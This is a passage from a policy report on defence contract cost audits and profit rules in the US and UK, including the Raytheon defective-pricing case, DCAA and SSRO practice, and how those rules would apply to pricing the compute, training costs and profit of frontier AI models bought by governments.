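The auditors recommend a reduction, but the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, decides whether to demand it. Pentagon contracting officers can also refer the case to specialists at the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), according to DCMA's *Defective Pricing Team*.

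### The Raytheon case

In the largest recent case of this kind, Raytheon, the missile and radar maker, settled with the government in October 2024 for over $950 million. About $575 million of that was for the pricing cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing*. The total also included penalties for bribing a Qatari official and breaking export rules.

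Raytheon agreed to a $428 million civil settlement under the False Claims Act. It admitted that it failed to disclose its true labour and material costs while negotiating many contracts between 2009 and 2020, and that it earned profits above the negotiated rates. It also admitted billing the same costs twice on one contract.

The criminal case concerned two contracts that the Pentagon had placed on behalf of a foreign partner, one for Patriot missile systems and one for operating a radar. Raytheon employees gave the Pentagon false information in 2012–13 and again in 2017–18, and the Pentagon overpaid by more than $111 million. Raytheon agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $146.8 million and accept an independent monitor for three years. It also had to compensate the Pentagon for the $111 million, but the department credited that sum against the civil settlement.

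The case shows that the government can recover large sums under the law, but very slowly. The earliest contracts were about 15 years old when Raytheon settled. Auditors were paying attention to the company. In 2024 DCAA had around 300 staff assigned to General Dynamics and Raytheon's parent company, RTX, far more than are assigned to any AI developer.

Part of the case came from a whistleblower suit that Karen Atesoglu, a former Raytheon employee, had filed under the False Claims Act. She received $4.2 million, about 1% of the settlement. Whistleblowers normally get 15% to 25% of what the government recovers in suits it takes up, so her allegations probably covered only a small part of the settlement.

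### What the audits achieve

DCAA's *Management Discussion and Analysis* for the 2025 financial year reports that the agency examined $788.4 billion of contract costs and identified $5.3 billion in savings, or about $7.50 for every dollar it spent. The agency oversees about 9,000 contractors.

In 2024 the agency reported $5.1 billion in savings, of which $1.7 billion was an estimate of the value of its checks on suppliers' accounting systems. Much of the rest came from audits of proposals, where a saving is the amount officials cut from the supplier's request. A supplier that expects an audit can ask for more, so some of these savings may be padding it never expected to keep.

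However, the figure leaves out some of the deterrent effect. In 2024 suppliers withdrew $4.2 billion from 1,229 of their annual cost claims, either because they realised auditors would reject the costs or because they agreed with an auditor that they had made a mistake.

Audits return far more per dollar when they are done before the price is fixed. *DCAA Annual Report to Congress* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that in 2025 audits of proposals returned $16.20 per dollar, while audits of costs that suppliers had already incurred returned $1.80. In the cases they closed in 2024, contracting officers upheld only 48.9% of the money that auditors had questioned. For incurred costs the share was 31.4%, and it rose to 42.6% in 2025.

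For years DCAA was notorious for its backlog of incurred-cost audits. According to the GAO, it had largely cleared the backlog by the end of the 2018 financial year, before it began hiring private accounting firms for the work. Agency officials mainly credited sampling, which let them audit only the riskier claims in full. In 2024 DCAA produced 530 full reports on incurred costs and closed 3,058 other claims with a short memo.

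The agency counted 19 very large audits that had been waiting for more than a year in 2024, with a total value of $23.4 billion. These totals are approximate, because its yearly figures add up to 23 audits and $25.5 billion. Most of the delayed audits concerned one contractor whose litigation had stopped the work.

Audits of certified data are slow as well. DCAA groups them with its audits of accounting systems, and audits in this group took an average of 291 days in 2024. The agency has since lost staff under the government's resignation scheme, but it has created a central unit to manage this kind of audit.

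The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) has so far done little work on other transaction agreements, the type of contract the Pentagon uses to buy frontier AI. In 2024 it advised on $557 million worth of these agreements, compared with the $600 billion of costs it examined in its audits.

### The British system

In Britain, the duty to disclose costs continues after the parties agree the price. Under the Defence Reform Act 2014, a supplier with a regulated single-source contract must keep the "relevant records" that the ministry needs to check the price and the costs behind it, and must let officials inspect them. The supplier must also send reports on a fixed schedule. The first set out the agreed price and expected costs, and later ones show the actual costs.

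Suppliers file these reports in the Defence Contract Analysis and Reporting System (DefCARS), a database that the SSRO runs. Ministry officials can use it to compare suppliers' costs. US certified-data rules have no exact equivalent, and each disclosure under them serves one negotiation.

If a supplier fails to report or keep records, the ministry can issue a compliance notice and then a penalty notice. The SSRO cannot impose a fine itself, but the supplier can ask it to review the penalty. In price disputes, the SSRO can give opinions, which are advisory, or make determinations, which bind both sides.

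These arrangements have not produced reliably punctual reporting. In 2025/26, suppliers submitted only 66% of their reports on time, against a target of more than 75%, according to the SSRO. But a month after the reporting year ended, only 3% of reports still had unresolved problems, which was within the target. The ministry is also using the data more, and its use of one set of DefCARS reports rose by 43% during the year.

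The SSRO's *Recommendations to the Secretary of State* (2026) call persistent non-compliance with the reporting rules a significant challenge and ask for enforcement powers like those of regulators in other sectors. The regulator's access to information is largely limited to the standard reports, and at times it has been unable to get the data it needed for its reviews and guidance. Two parliamentary committees had raised the same weakness.

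The SSRO also describes an "enforcement gap" at the point of entry. Neither side can get a binding ruling on its own about whether a contract falls under the regulations, so the ministry and a supplier have no simple way to settle a disagreement about this. An AI developer new to defence would be well placed to exploit this gap, because it could often dispute whether its contract was truly single-source.

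At the same time, the regulator wants suppliers to report less. It recommends that the ministry ask for some reports only when it needs them, and that suppliers normally use their own cost categories instead of a structure designed by the state. The second change would suit an AI developer, whose main costs are chips, electricity and engineers. The SSRO's *Compliance and review methodology consultation* (2025) responded to another industry complaint, that it was unfair to compare suppliers by how often their reports were correct the first time.

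The ministry may also raise the threshold for regulated contracts, which has been £5 million since 2014, to as much as £25 million. By the SSRO's figures, the higher threshold would have excluded 249 of the contracts running in August 2025, or 58% by number but only 2.4% by value. The SSRO prefers a smaller rise to about £10 million, which would have excluded 34% of the contracts and 0.8% of the value.

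Dropping so little of the value seems sensible for shipyards and missile makers. Judging by the size of the deals governments have announced so far, it would matter more for AI, where the contracts are new and often small. A ministry could spend £20 million a year with a developer across several contracts and never see its costs, though Palantir's £240 million deal would remain far above any of the proposed thresholds.

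### What an auditor could inspect at an AI developer

No government has published a cost audit of a frontier AI developer. Judging by the defence rules, an auditor would ask for four kinds of record, some of which would be much easier to check than others.

Contracts for computing are the simplest to audit. A developer that rents chips has signed leases, invoices and payment records, which the auditor can compare with the certified rate. The headline rate may not be the true cost, because cloud companies give volume discounts and credits for future use, and some own shares in the developers they supply. An auditor would need every side agreement with the cloud company as well as the lease. If a rebate cut the $2.40 rate to $2.20 after the first 50 million hours across all the developer's work, the developer should disclose it.

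An audit of a developer's costs usually stops at the cloud company. Renting out computing is a commercial service, so the cloud company would not normally have to certify its own costs, and the auditor would see what the developer paid but not what the chips cost to run. A developer such as Google, which runs its models in its own data centres, has no outside invoice for that computing. Under the American statute, a transfer between two divisions of a company counts as a subcontract, but the exemption for commercial services can apply there too.

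Usage meters record how many tokens the customer used and how many chip-hours the work took. The auditor needs both because the cost per token depends on how busy the chips are. Suppose a chip that costs $2.40 an hour can produce 3 million tokens an hour. A million tokens then cost $0.80 if the chip is always busy. If the agency insists on its own isolated machines and keeps them busy only a third of the time, a million tokens cost $2.40. A developer could certify the rental rate correctly and still triple the price by understating how busy the machines would be.

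To avoid repeating the Bloodhound mistake, an AI audit would need someone who understands how models run on chips to work with the accountant. The agency can itself also count the tokens it sends and receives, which gives it a check independent of the developer's meter.

The split of capacity between customers is the hardest part to audit. For example, a cluster of chips might cost $240 million a year and serve both the public and an agency. The agency sends 6% of the tokens, but its long documents and difficult questions take up 10% of the chip-hours. Its share of the cost is $14.4 million if measured by tokens and $24 million if measured by chip-hours. Both measurements are accurate, and choosing between them is a judgement. The certified-data rules would require the developer to disclose both figures but would not specify which one to use.

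Idle time raises the same difficulty, since a developer keeps spare capacity for busy hours and someone has to pay for it. So does training new models, if the developer does it on the same chips at night. Whether the buyer should pay for any of that training is a separate question. The auditor would need the log showing which job each chip was running, and totals for the whole cluster. Without the totals, a developer could charge the same idle hours to two government contracts.

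Developers would probably object that such logs expose their other customers. An auditor would need only hours and token counts by customer, with the names removed, and would not need to read prompts or use the model. This is much less access than a safety evaluator needs. A private accounting firm could also do the work under a confidentiality agreement, and DCAA already gives such firms over a hundred incurred-cost audits a year.

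OpenAI's agreement places its engineers inside military units, and their hours could be a large part of the cost. Shipyard welders record their time against a particular job, but salaried software engineers often don't record their hours, and one engineer may work on an agency's system and a commercial product in the same day. An auditor could use travel bookings and entry logs as a rough check on staff at secure sites. There may be no records to examine for engineers at the developer's own offices, and an auditor cannot reconstruct their hours two years later, so the contract would have to require timesheets from the first day.

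## Which costs the buyer pays

Whether a government that buys an AI model should pay for any of its training depends on the rules about allowable costs, the costs that a supplier may count towards its price. An auditor may confirm that the developer spent $2 billion on training, but the rules determine how much of that can count towards the price. In Britain the standard price of a regulated contract is the allowable costs plus a percentage of them as profit. At a profit rate of 8%, every £100 that officials accept as allowable adds £108 to the price.

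In the United States, Part 31 of the FAR determines what the government reimburses under a cost-plus contract. Under a fixed-price contract, officials use it to estimate what the work should cost, but the two sides have to agree only on the total. According to a summary by the consultancy HKA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the December 2025 law that exempts nontraditional defense contractors from providing certified cost data also directs the Pentagon to exempt them from Part 31, unless a senior contracting official waives the exemption in writing. Like the duty to certify, Part 31 therefore matters to most frontier AI developers mainly as a possible contract term. Both countries' rules took shape around conventional defence suppliers, and the applications to AI below are inferences.

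### The tests a cost must pass

British law requires a cost to be appropriate, attributable to the contract and reasonable in the circumstances. The SSRO's *Allowable Costs Guidance* (2026) explains each word:

- A cost is appropriate if an informed, reasonable person would accept that this type of spending helps to perform the contract, and if it would withstand public scrutiny.
- It is attributable if the supplier really incurs it, it helps to perform this contract, the supplier charges it on a consistent or agreed basis, and nobody else has paid for it or will.
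- It is reasonable if the amount fits the job, matches what the supplier spends in similar circumstances and shows due regard for economy.

If a shipyard hires a crane to build a submarine, the cost of the crane passes the first test. The cost fails the second test if another customer has already paid for the same crane-hours, and the third if the shipyard paid twice its usual rate for no good reason. When the ministry challenges a cost, the supplier has to prove that the cost is allowable.

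The American list is longer. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten rulebook, a cost is allowable only if it is reasonable and allocable, follows the relevant accounting standards, complies with the contract and does not fall under a specific exclusion. A reasonable cost is no more than a reasonable person would incur in running a competitive business. Officials must examine costs especially carefully at firms that face little competition, and they may not presume that a cost is reasonable because the supplier incurred it. "Allocable" is close to the British "attributable" and covers costs incurred specifically for the contract, plus a fair share of costs that also benefit other work.

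The Pentagon has used the rewritten text since 1 February 2026, under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 31*. One change in wording could help an AI developer. Under the older text, FAR's *Subpart 31.2*, an allocable cost had to be chargeable according to the benefits received or some other fair relationship, and it also had to fit one of three descriptions. The third was that the cost was necessary to the overall operation of the business. Under the new text, meeting any one of these four conditions is enough. On a literal reading, a developer could now argue that training is allocable because it is necessary to its business, regardless of who benefits. The practical effect is probably small, because a separate rule still requires suppliers to spread shared costs according to benefit.

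Both countries refuse to pay for entertainment, fines, and losses on other contracts. They also exclude interest on borrowing, which could be large for a developer that borrows to buy chips. Britain instead compensates suppliers for their capital through the profit rate.

### Direct costs and overheads

Direct costs, such as the steel in a particular hull, are for one contract, while overheads, such as the personnel department, support many. Suppliers usually recover overheads through a rate. If a yard's shared workshops cost £30 million a year and its welders work 600,000 hours a year, the rate is £50 per welding hour. A job that takes 1,000 welding hours is then charged £50,000 for the workshops.

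The welding hours are the base, the measure that a supplier uses to divide a shared cost among its contracts. Changing the base changes every customer's bill without changing what the supplier spends. The SSRO advises choosing the base that most closely follows what drives the cost, so labour hours may suit one cost and headcount another. The American rules require a base that reflects the benefits each contract receives. Once officials have accepted a base, the supplier may not remove parts of it, and the two sides may have to revise the method if the business changes significantly.

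These rules help with the shared cluster described earlier, where an agency sent 6% of the tokens but used 10% of the chip-hours. A cluster's cost depends on how long it runs, so chip-hours are the better base under the British guidance and probably under the American rule too. Labour hours, the traditional base in a factory, would work badly because a developer has few employees dedicated to any one customer. If it spread its computing costs over those employees' hours, a military customer with the developer's engineers on site would pay for chips that mostly served the public.

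The two countries differ on spare capacity. Britain generally pays for it only if the ministry has decided that it needs the capacity for uncertain or urgent defence demands, or if an unforeseeable change in the ministry's policy has left it unused. The American rules allow the cost if the capacity is necessary, or was reasonable when the supplier acquired it, and the supplier cannot sensibly rent it out or sell it. A developer can normally put spare chips to other uses, but it cannot easily do this with machines it has isolated for classified work. A ministry that wants such machines on standby should therefore agree in writing what it will pay for them.

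### The Cost Accounting Standards

A supplier with several contracts could charge an engineer's travel directly to one and recover the cost of similar travel through overheads on all of them, so the first customer would pay twice. The Cost Accounting Standards are meant to prevent this. They are American rules on how large contractors measure their costs, assign them to years and allocate them to contracts. A rule that took effect in August 2026 rescinded four of the 19 standards, according to *CAS Board Formally Rescinds Four Standards*, a note by the accountancy firm BDO.

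Section 1806 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for the 2026 financial year greatly reduced the number of contracts covered by the Cost Accounting Standards. It raised the threshold for a single contract from $2.5 million to $35 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. The old rules also exempted a company's smaller contracts until it won a covered contract of at least $7.5 million, a condition the new threshold makes redundant. Companies with "full" coverage must follow all the standards, rather than the few that apply under "modified" coverage. The threshold for full coverage rose from $50 million to $100 million of covered awards in one accounting period.

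The act required the government to implement these changes by mid-June 2026. The CAS Board, which sets the standards, published its proposal on 20 March but did not issue the final rule until 1 September, according to *Cost Accounting Standards Board Issues Two New Final Rules* (2026), an official notice. The rule was to take effect 30 days after publication, around the start of October.

The same rule settled how to treat indefinite delivery contracts, under which an agency places orders as it needs them. Officials compare the whole contract with the threshold if one supplier holds it, but compare each order separately if several suppliers share it, according to the law firm Venable's explainer, *Final Rule Ends Years-Long Debate on How to Apply the CAS* (2026). An AI developer that took ten orders of $30 million each under a shared contract would not be subject to the standards, despite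 earning $300 million. If it held the contract alone, the standards could apply to all ten orders.

The act also exempts the commercial parts of a contract, even if the rest is covered. From 2028, it bars anyone from a government audit agency such as DCAA from sitting on the board that writes the standards, while a representative of contractors will keep a seat.

### Research that nobody ordered

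Defence companies do some research that no contract or grant directly pays for, which the American rules call independent research and development. Government customers still pay part of the cost, because a supplier may treat it as an overhead if it is reasonable and allocable. The supplier normally spreads this overhead over its contracts on the same base as its head-office expenses.

Training a general-purpose model fits the definition of research and development fairly well. The early experiments are research, and the main run is development, which the rules define as the design and testing of a potential new product. Developers train a model once and then supply the computation that runs it, so the main run does not seem to be production, though a buyer might object that it creates what the developer sells.

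The difficulty is that suppliers may charge only for the current year's research. An agency using a model that the developer trained last year would therefore pay a share of the cost of the next model but nothing towards the one it uses.

An exception covers a specific product that a company has developed at its own risk, expecting to recover the cost from sales. The company must be able to identify the total cost and spread it reasonably over sales of the product. It cannot use the exception if it charges the government for its current research in the usual way, or did so while developing the product. A developer would therefore have to choose between the exception and the ordinary rule. Suppose it spent $2 billion on training last year and is spending $6 billion this year, and the government's share is 1% under either rule. The exception would bring in $20 million and the ordinary rule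 $60 million. Developers would prefer the ordinary rule for as long as their training budgets kept growing.

The Pentagon adds two conditions. A supplier that charges more than $11 million a year of its own research and bidding costs to Pentagon contracts must report the research projects to a defence database and update the entries annually. The $11 million excludes costs charged to fixed-price contracts without cost incentives. The Pentagon also caps what it pays towards these costs at the amount that the supplier's chief executive determines will advance the Pentagon's future technology. This is a weak check because the chief executive has an interest in the amount.

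The Code of Federal Regulations' *931.205-18 Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs* (2024) allows the Department of Energy to pay for a supplier's research only if the research has a potential benefit or relationship to the department's mission. A general-purpose model has some potential use in almost any mission, so this test would exclude very little research on such models.

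In Britain, the cost of research may be allowable if the supplier could not have provided the goods without it, if the research maintains skills that defence contracts require, or if the ministry explicitly agreed to it. British rules are also more lenient about earlier spending. A supplier may record development as an asset on its balance sheet and charge the cost over several years, so the ministry could help pay for developing the model it actually uses.

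### One training run, every customer

A developer spends $2 billion on a training run and sells the resulting model to banks, software companies, the public and one government. The government uses 1% of the tokens but brings in 3% of the revenue, because it pays extra for isolated machines and support. It also accounts for 2% of the developer's costs other than training. The developer would have trained the model without the government's business.

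| Way of sharing the cost | Government's share | Government's bill |
|---|---|---|
| By tokens used | 1% | $20 million |
| By the developer's other costs | 2% | $40 million |
| By revenue | 3% | $60 million |
| Added costs only | none | nothing |

A training run costs the same whether or not the government buys the model, so nothing about the run shows what share of its cost the government should pay. Any way of dividing the cost is a convention.

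Sharing costs by tokens resembles the American test of relative benefit and the British advice to choose a base that reflects use. It favours the government here because the government pays three times the average price per token, and the agency can check it against its own token count. However, a token the developer's best model uses on a hard problem is worth more than one a small model uses to sort email. If free users account for half of all tokens and the developer leaves them out, the government's share doubles to 2%. The American ban on removing parts of an accepted base would stop the developer from leaving them out later, but it would not settle whether the original base should include them. The older American text lists free goods and samples among the forms of advertising, most of which the government does not pay for.

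Dividing training costs among customers in proportion to the other costs of serving them is closest to how American defence suppliers usually spread their own research costs. However, this method charges more for training to customers that are expensive to serve. A ministry that insists on isolated machines already pays more for inference, and would pay more for training too, even though its use of the model is no greater.

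Allocating the training cost by revenue resembles the American exception for products developed at the company's own risk, which spreads the cost over sales, though its text does not specify whether sales means units or money. This method benefits the developer and its other customers, who carry less of the cost. One argument for it is that customers who value a product more usually pay more towards its development. But it is circular when officials are trying to set a price, because the price affects the share of the cost used to justify it. Suppose the developer's total revenue is $10 billion, of which the government pays $300 million. If the developer persuades the government to pay $400 million, the government's share of revenue rises from 3% to almost 4%, and its share of the $2 billion training cost rises from $60 million to about $79 million. About $19 million of the increase would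 then appear justified only because the price went up.

If only added costs count, the government pays what the developer spends because of its contract, and commercial customers pay for training. This resembles the rule for direct costs. The British bar on recovering a cost twice also supports this method if commercial prices already cover the whole $2 billion, though a developer that is still losing money could answer that nobody has yet paid for the run. Neither country limits suppliers to their added costs, and the British test accepts research that the supplier needed in order to provide the goods. The government would gain most from this method, but if every customer insisted on it, nobody would pay for training.

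The method does work for anything that only the government needs. If the developer spends $5 million adapting the model to classified documents, the government should pay all of it as a direct cost.

Of these methods, sharing by use seems the fairest starting point for a government, provided that it adjusts for the size of the model. Governments should refuse sharing by revenue, because the supplier can change a government's share by changing its prices. A government with a small share also has some protection against inflated costs, which the buyers of Bloodhound lacked. A developer that wastes $100 million on a training run recovers only $1 million from a customer with a 1% share and has to recover the rest elsewhere, so it has little reason to inflate the cost. That protection disappears if a developer trains a model mainly for one government.

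Governments can still overpay if each negotiates alone. A developer could allocate the cost of the training run by token use for one government and by revenue for another, choosing whichever gave the larger figure, and the shares could add up to more than the run cost. The SSRO advises extra care when a supplier's costing system for ministry work differs from the one it uses elsewhere. To apply that advice, officials would have to see how the developer divided the entire $2 billion among its customers, at least as percentages with the other customers' names removed.

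The buyer and supplier can settle the choice early with an advance agreement, a written deal on how to treat unusual costs. The American rules recommend these agreements and list a supplier's own research among the suitable subjects. Ideally, the two sides sign before the supplier spends the money. If the model already exists, an agreement could still set the method for the next one. An advance agreement cannot make an excluded cost, such as interest, allowable.

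### Failed runs and short-lived models

Developers also spend money on training runs they abandon. If this developer spent $1 billion on failed runs before the successful one, the government's 1% share would rise from $20 million to $30 million.

Britain treats research that missed its objectives like any other research, so the ministry might well pay for a failed training run. The ordinary American rule does not require success either. The exception for a specific product is less favourable to developers, because a failed run has no sales over which to spread its cost. The developer would have to show that the failed run was a step towards the model it eventually sold.

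Paying for failed research is reasonable, since a buyer that paid only for successes would get the results without bearing the risk. But the British guidance does not normally allow the cost of faulty workmanship caused by poor skills, training, systems or materials. A training run that tests a promising idea and gives poor results is research, while one that collapses because engineers configured the chips wrongly looks more like faulty workmanship. Officials would often struggle to tell the two apart, especially as the developer's staff would write the account of what went wrong.

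If the government itself commissions a training run and the run costs more than the contract price, FAR's *31.205-48 Research and development costs* bars the developer from charging the excess to any other government contract.

Successful models create a problem too, because a developer may replace one within months. If the developer treated the $2 billion model as an asset with a two-year life, it would charge about $83 million a month, and the government's 1% share would be roughly $830,000. If a better model replaced it after six months, $1.5 billion would remain uncharged, including $15 million of the government's share. American rules do not let a supplier charge the government for the loss when it writes down an asset that has lost value. Britain reviews such cases individually.

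To avoid that loss, the developer would want to assume a short life for the model. Over six months, the government would pay about $3.3 million a month to cover its $20 million share. But agencies tend to change models slowly because each new one needs security testing. If the government kept the old model for two years at the same monthly charge, it would pay $80 million. The British guidance rules this out, since the ministry should not pay depreciation on an asset whose cost it has already covered. The American rules are less firm and list charges for fully depreciated assets among the subjects for advance agreements. A contract can avoid the dispute by fixing the total contribution to training instead of a monthly charge.

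### Profit inside a corporate group

A group of companies can earn extra profit by buying from itself. If a subsidiary adds 10% profit to its costs, and its parent treats that price as a cost and adds another 10%, the buyer pays profit on profit. Britain removes the duplicate profit through an adjustment called "profit on cost once".

The SSRO illustrates the adjustment with a main contractor that has £200 million of its own costs, a subsidiary with £50 million and a second subsidiary, further down the chain, with £25 million. If each company adds profit to its own costs and to the price charged by the company below it, the ministry pays £313.98 million. The adjustment takes £8.75 million of the subsidiaries' profit out of the main contractor's costs, and the price falls to £304.41 million. The subsidiaries keep their return on capital and any reward for taking more risk than the main contractor.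 The adjustment covers only subcontracts of at least £250,000 that the group awarded without competition and did not price commercially.

In July 2026 the SSRO recommended replacing this calculation because it considers it too complex and some suppliers have resorted to workarounds. Under its "pass-through" proposal, each company in the group would earn profit on its own costs, and the company above would pass that price on without adding profit to it. In the example, that would lower the price to about £302.5 million. The SSRO also noted that all ten members of an international network of cost specialists, including the United States, France and Germany, adjust prices to limit this layering.

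In the United States, when companies under common control sell to one another, the supplier must normally charge the government for the transfer at cost. It may use a price instead if the selling company routinely charges one for commercial work, the item qualifies for an exemption from certified cost data, as a commercial product does, and the contracting officer has not determined that the price is unreasonable.

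These rules would matter most to an AI buyer for computing. Suppose $1.5 billion of the $2 billion training run goes on chips rented at $2.40 an hour, and each chip-hour costs the cloud company $1.80. The cloud company's profit is then $375 million, and the government pays 1% of that, or $3.75 million, before the developer adds any profit of its own.

If the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, the American rule starts from $1.80. But a group that also rents chips to outside customers could probably use the exception and charge $2.40. The British adjustment would not apply either if the subcontract had a commercial price. In both countries, a commercial market for computing could therefore matter more than whether the two companies belong to the same group. Officials could still insist on a volume discount, since under the American text a catalogue price should be adjusted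 for the quantity bought.

Many links between developers and cloud companies are looser than common ownership. An investor with a quarter of a developer's shares may also be its main source of chips. The British adjustment applies only to companies in the same legal group, so it would not cover this relationship. The SSRO has suggested that the ministry consider a wider test from accounting standards, "significant influence", which generally means owning more than 20%. According to the consultancy Redstone GCI's guide, *Intercompany Transaction Cost Restrictions and Allowability for Government Contractors*, the American FAR does not define common control, and people generally presume it where a parent owns or manages both companies, so a minority investor would probably not qualify. Officials would then have to rely on the general test of reasonableness, and the best evidence would be the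 rate the same cloud company charges developers in which it owns no shares.

An investor might also buy shares in a developer with computing time instead of cash. Suppose it provides chip time worth $1 billion at its list price of $2.40 an hour, and receives shares that other investors would have bought for $800 million. The British guidance counts the fair value of what a supplier gives up as a cost, and generally excludes notional values. On that basis the developer paid $800 million, or $1.92 an hour, and officials should use that rate. To calculate it, they would need the terms of both the share sale and the computing contract.

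## Profit formulas

After officials and a supplier agree on which costs count, they still have to agree on the profit. For single-source contracts, Britain uses a formula that leaves the two sides a limited range to bargain over. The Pentagon scores each contract on several factors to give its negotiators a non-binding profit target.

### Four steps to a British price

The standard British price comes from one line of arithmetic:

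price = allowable costs × (1 + contract profit rate)

The SSRO's *Guidance on the baseline profit rate and its adjustment 2026/27* (2026) sets out four steps for working out the contract profit rate, which is a percentage of cost. Officials start with the baseline profit rate, which is 9.10% for contracts agreed in the 2026/27 financial year. They add or subtract up to a quarter of that figure, depending on how much risk the supplier carries. They may then add an incentive, which the supplier earns only if it achieves a specified result. Finally, they adjust for the capital that the supplier has tied up in the work. The guidance gives two examples:

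| Step | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline profit rate | 9.10% | 9.10% |
| Cost risk adjustment | −2.27 points | +2.27 points |
| Incentive adjustment | 0 | +1.00 point |
| Capital servicing adjustment | +2.90 points | −0.73 points |
| Contract profit rate | 9.73% | 11.64% |

On £100 million of allowable costs, the first supplier would receive £109.73 million. The second would receive £111.64 million if it earned its incentive. (A quarter of 9.10 is 2.275, but rounding up would break the limit.)

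The rate then stays the same for the life of the contract, even if the government changes the baseline, unless the two sides amend the contract. A company wholly owned by the government can agree to a baseline of zero.

### Where the 9.10% comes from

The baseline is an estimate of what companies earn on similar work elsewhere. Each year the SSRO selects comparator companies that develop, make, support or maintain equipment, or provide assets for others to use. It compares each company's operating profit with its cost of production (revenue minus operating profit) and removes the part of the return that pays for capital. The regulator's practice has been to take the median company in each group of activities, average the groups, and average the results over three years so that one unusual year does not move the rate far. The defence secretary makes the final decision and accepted the regulator's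 recommendation for 2026/27, according to the SSRO's *Baseline profit rate methodology March 2026* (2026).

Suppose a comparator has revenue of £112 million, costs of £100 million and £70 million of factories. Its profit is 12% of cost. At the official rate of 4.05% a year for fixed capital, the factories account for about £2.8 million of that profit, which leaves 9.2% for the baseline calculation. Without this subtraction the ministry would pay for capital twice, because the fourth step already compensates each supplier for its own capital.

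A frontier AI developer does not much resemble these companies. The guidance lists IT services, standard construction and ancillary services as work that may differ substantially from the activities used to set the baseline. Officials can raise or lower the rate for such work, but only within the risk adjustment and only with clear evidence that the ordinary rate would be unfair. The rate for an AI contract would therefore lie between 6.83% and 11.37% before any incentive or payment for capital.

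The largest software companies earn several times that on their costs, so a developer with a choice would try to avoid the formula. The regulations allow seven alternative pricing methods, including commercial pricing for products with a market price.

### Paying for risk

The SSRO uses "financial risk" to mean uncertainty about how profitable the contract will be for the supplier. Under a cost-plus contract, the adjustment starts at the full deduction of a quarter because the ministry bears any overrun. For most other contracts it starts at zero, and anyone who wants to change it must provide evidence.

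A supplier may also include a contingency for risk in its estimated costs. The guidance does not treat this as double payment, because the contingency covers the expected cost of problems, while the adjustment rewards the supplier for accepting that the estimate may be wrong. The two sides should not use the adjustment for a risk that belongs in the estimate.

The guidance groups the risks under four headings: technical risk; delivery and integration; efficiency and performance; and contract conditions, quality and reputation. Several of the examples would apply to an AI developer, which depends on a few chip suppliers and could face higher costs from new regulation. A developer could also cite damage to its reputation, if the damage came from taking the contract and threatened its finances. OpenAI, which faced a public backlash over its classified work in early 2026, could have argued for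 a higher rate on that ground. But a developer selling a mature chatbot at a fixed price per user carries little risk, except that people may use it more than the developer expected.

A disagreement over risk can change the profit by at most £4.54 million on £100 million of costs. According to the SSRO's July 2026 recommendations, the ministry was failing to use the full range of risk adjustments on its contracts, or was agreeing higher rates with little evidence that the supplier had taken on more risk.

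### Paying for capital

A shipyard has money tied up in docks and cranes, and it could have earned a return on that money elsewhere. The last step pays for this, which is why interest on borrowing is not normally an allowable cost. The government publishes three yearly rates, which for 2026/27 are:

- 4.05% on fixed capital, such as buildings and machines.
- 5.25% on positive working capital, which is the money a company needs to cover its bills and stock while it waits for customers to pay.
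- 4.18% on negative working capital, which arises when customers pay early or suppliers wait for their money. This amount is a deduction.

In the first official example, the supplier has £3 million of fixed capital, £1 million of working capital and yearly costs of £6 million. It earns £121,500 on the fixed capital and £52,500 on the working capital, a total of £174,000, or 2.90% of cost. In the second, the supplier has £1.5 million of fixed capital and minus £2.5 million of working capital. It earns £60,750 on the fixed capital, but £104,500 is deducted for the negative working capital, so the adjustment is minus 0.73% of cost.

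Capital employed means total assets minus all liabilities except interest-bearing debt. Officials generally leave out goodwill, shares in other companies, surplus cash and idle assets. They usually use the accounts of the business unit that will do the work and assume that the contract needs as much capital per pound of cost as the rest of the unit. This assumption is reasonable for a shipyard that builds several similar vessels. The regulations limit the risk and incentive adjustments to a fixed number of points but set no such limit on capital.

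### The 2026 reforms

On 14 May 2026 the minister, Pollard, announced the largest changes to the profit rules for some years. He said in a written statement that 47 of 49 major defence programmes were over budget and delayed when the government took office. He argued that companies that did mostly single-source work had been able to earn strong returns without competitive pressure, and that the ministry could imitate that pressure by making high profits depend on results.

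Only one of the changes took effect quickly. Since 5 June the maximum incentive has been 10 percentage points, up from 2, though it remains 2 for subcontracts. With the full incentive, a supplier on the baseline rate with £100 million of costs can now earn £19.1 million in profit, up from £11.1 million. The ministry decides whether to offer an incentive, and the SSRO's revised guidance requires the expected public benefit to outweigh both the payment and any extra costs the supplier incurs to earn it. The incentive's success depends mostly on choosing a result that officials can verify.

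On 9 June, the House of Lords committee that examines new regulations drew special attention to the change on the ground that it was politically or legally important or raised issues of public policy, according to the UK Parliament's *Single Source Contract (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026).

The regulator, the SSRO, was also cautious, and warned against paying extra for results that the supplier would have delivered anyway. Officials had used incentives in fewer than 20% of regulated contracts, and even fewer included the full amount. The SSRO thought the existing range of profit rates, which it put at about 6.8% to 18.6%, was adequate for most contracts. That upper figure probably predates the new cap, since the first three steps alone can now reach 21.37%.

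The Ministry of Defence's *Defence firms incentivised to deliver on time* explains that a second statutory instrument will carry the other changes, which include raising the threshold for regulated contracts to £25 million. Two concern profit:

- Suppliers would start from a lower profit on low-risk contracts, either because the work is in a low-risk sector or because the ministry has agreed to meet all their reasonable costs. They could then earn their way back to current profit levels through incentives.
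- An "innovation uplift" would reward suppliers that spend their own money developing products without a guaranteed contract or government funding.

Neither announcement gave the new starting rates or the size of the uplift.

Ministers promised the second instrument before Parliament's summer recess, but it was not in force at the start of August. In July the SSRO still gave the threshold as £5 million and said the ministry was considering an increase. On 30 July SSRO staff expected further changes to the legislation. SSRO (2026), a call for views on its guidance that opened on 5 August, described the ministry's review of the regulations as current and did not mention a new instrument. At that point the lower starting rates and the innovation uplift were still proposals, and the ministry appears to have missed its deadline.

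### The American method

Pentagon negotiators use the "weighted guidelines", a scoring method in the Pentagon's supplement to the FAR. The values below are from the supplement before the Pentagon adopted its rewritten procurement rules in February 2026, so anyone pricing a new contract should check them against the current text.

| Factor | Normal value | Range | Applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance risk, ordinary work | 5% | 3–7% | Contract cost |
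| Performance risk, innovative technology | 9% | 7–11% | Contract cost |
| Contract type risk, fixed price without government financing | 5% | 4–6% | Contract cost |
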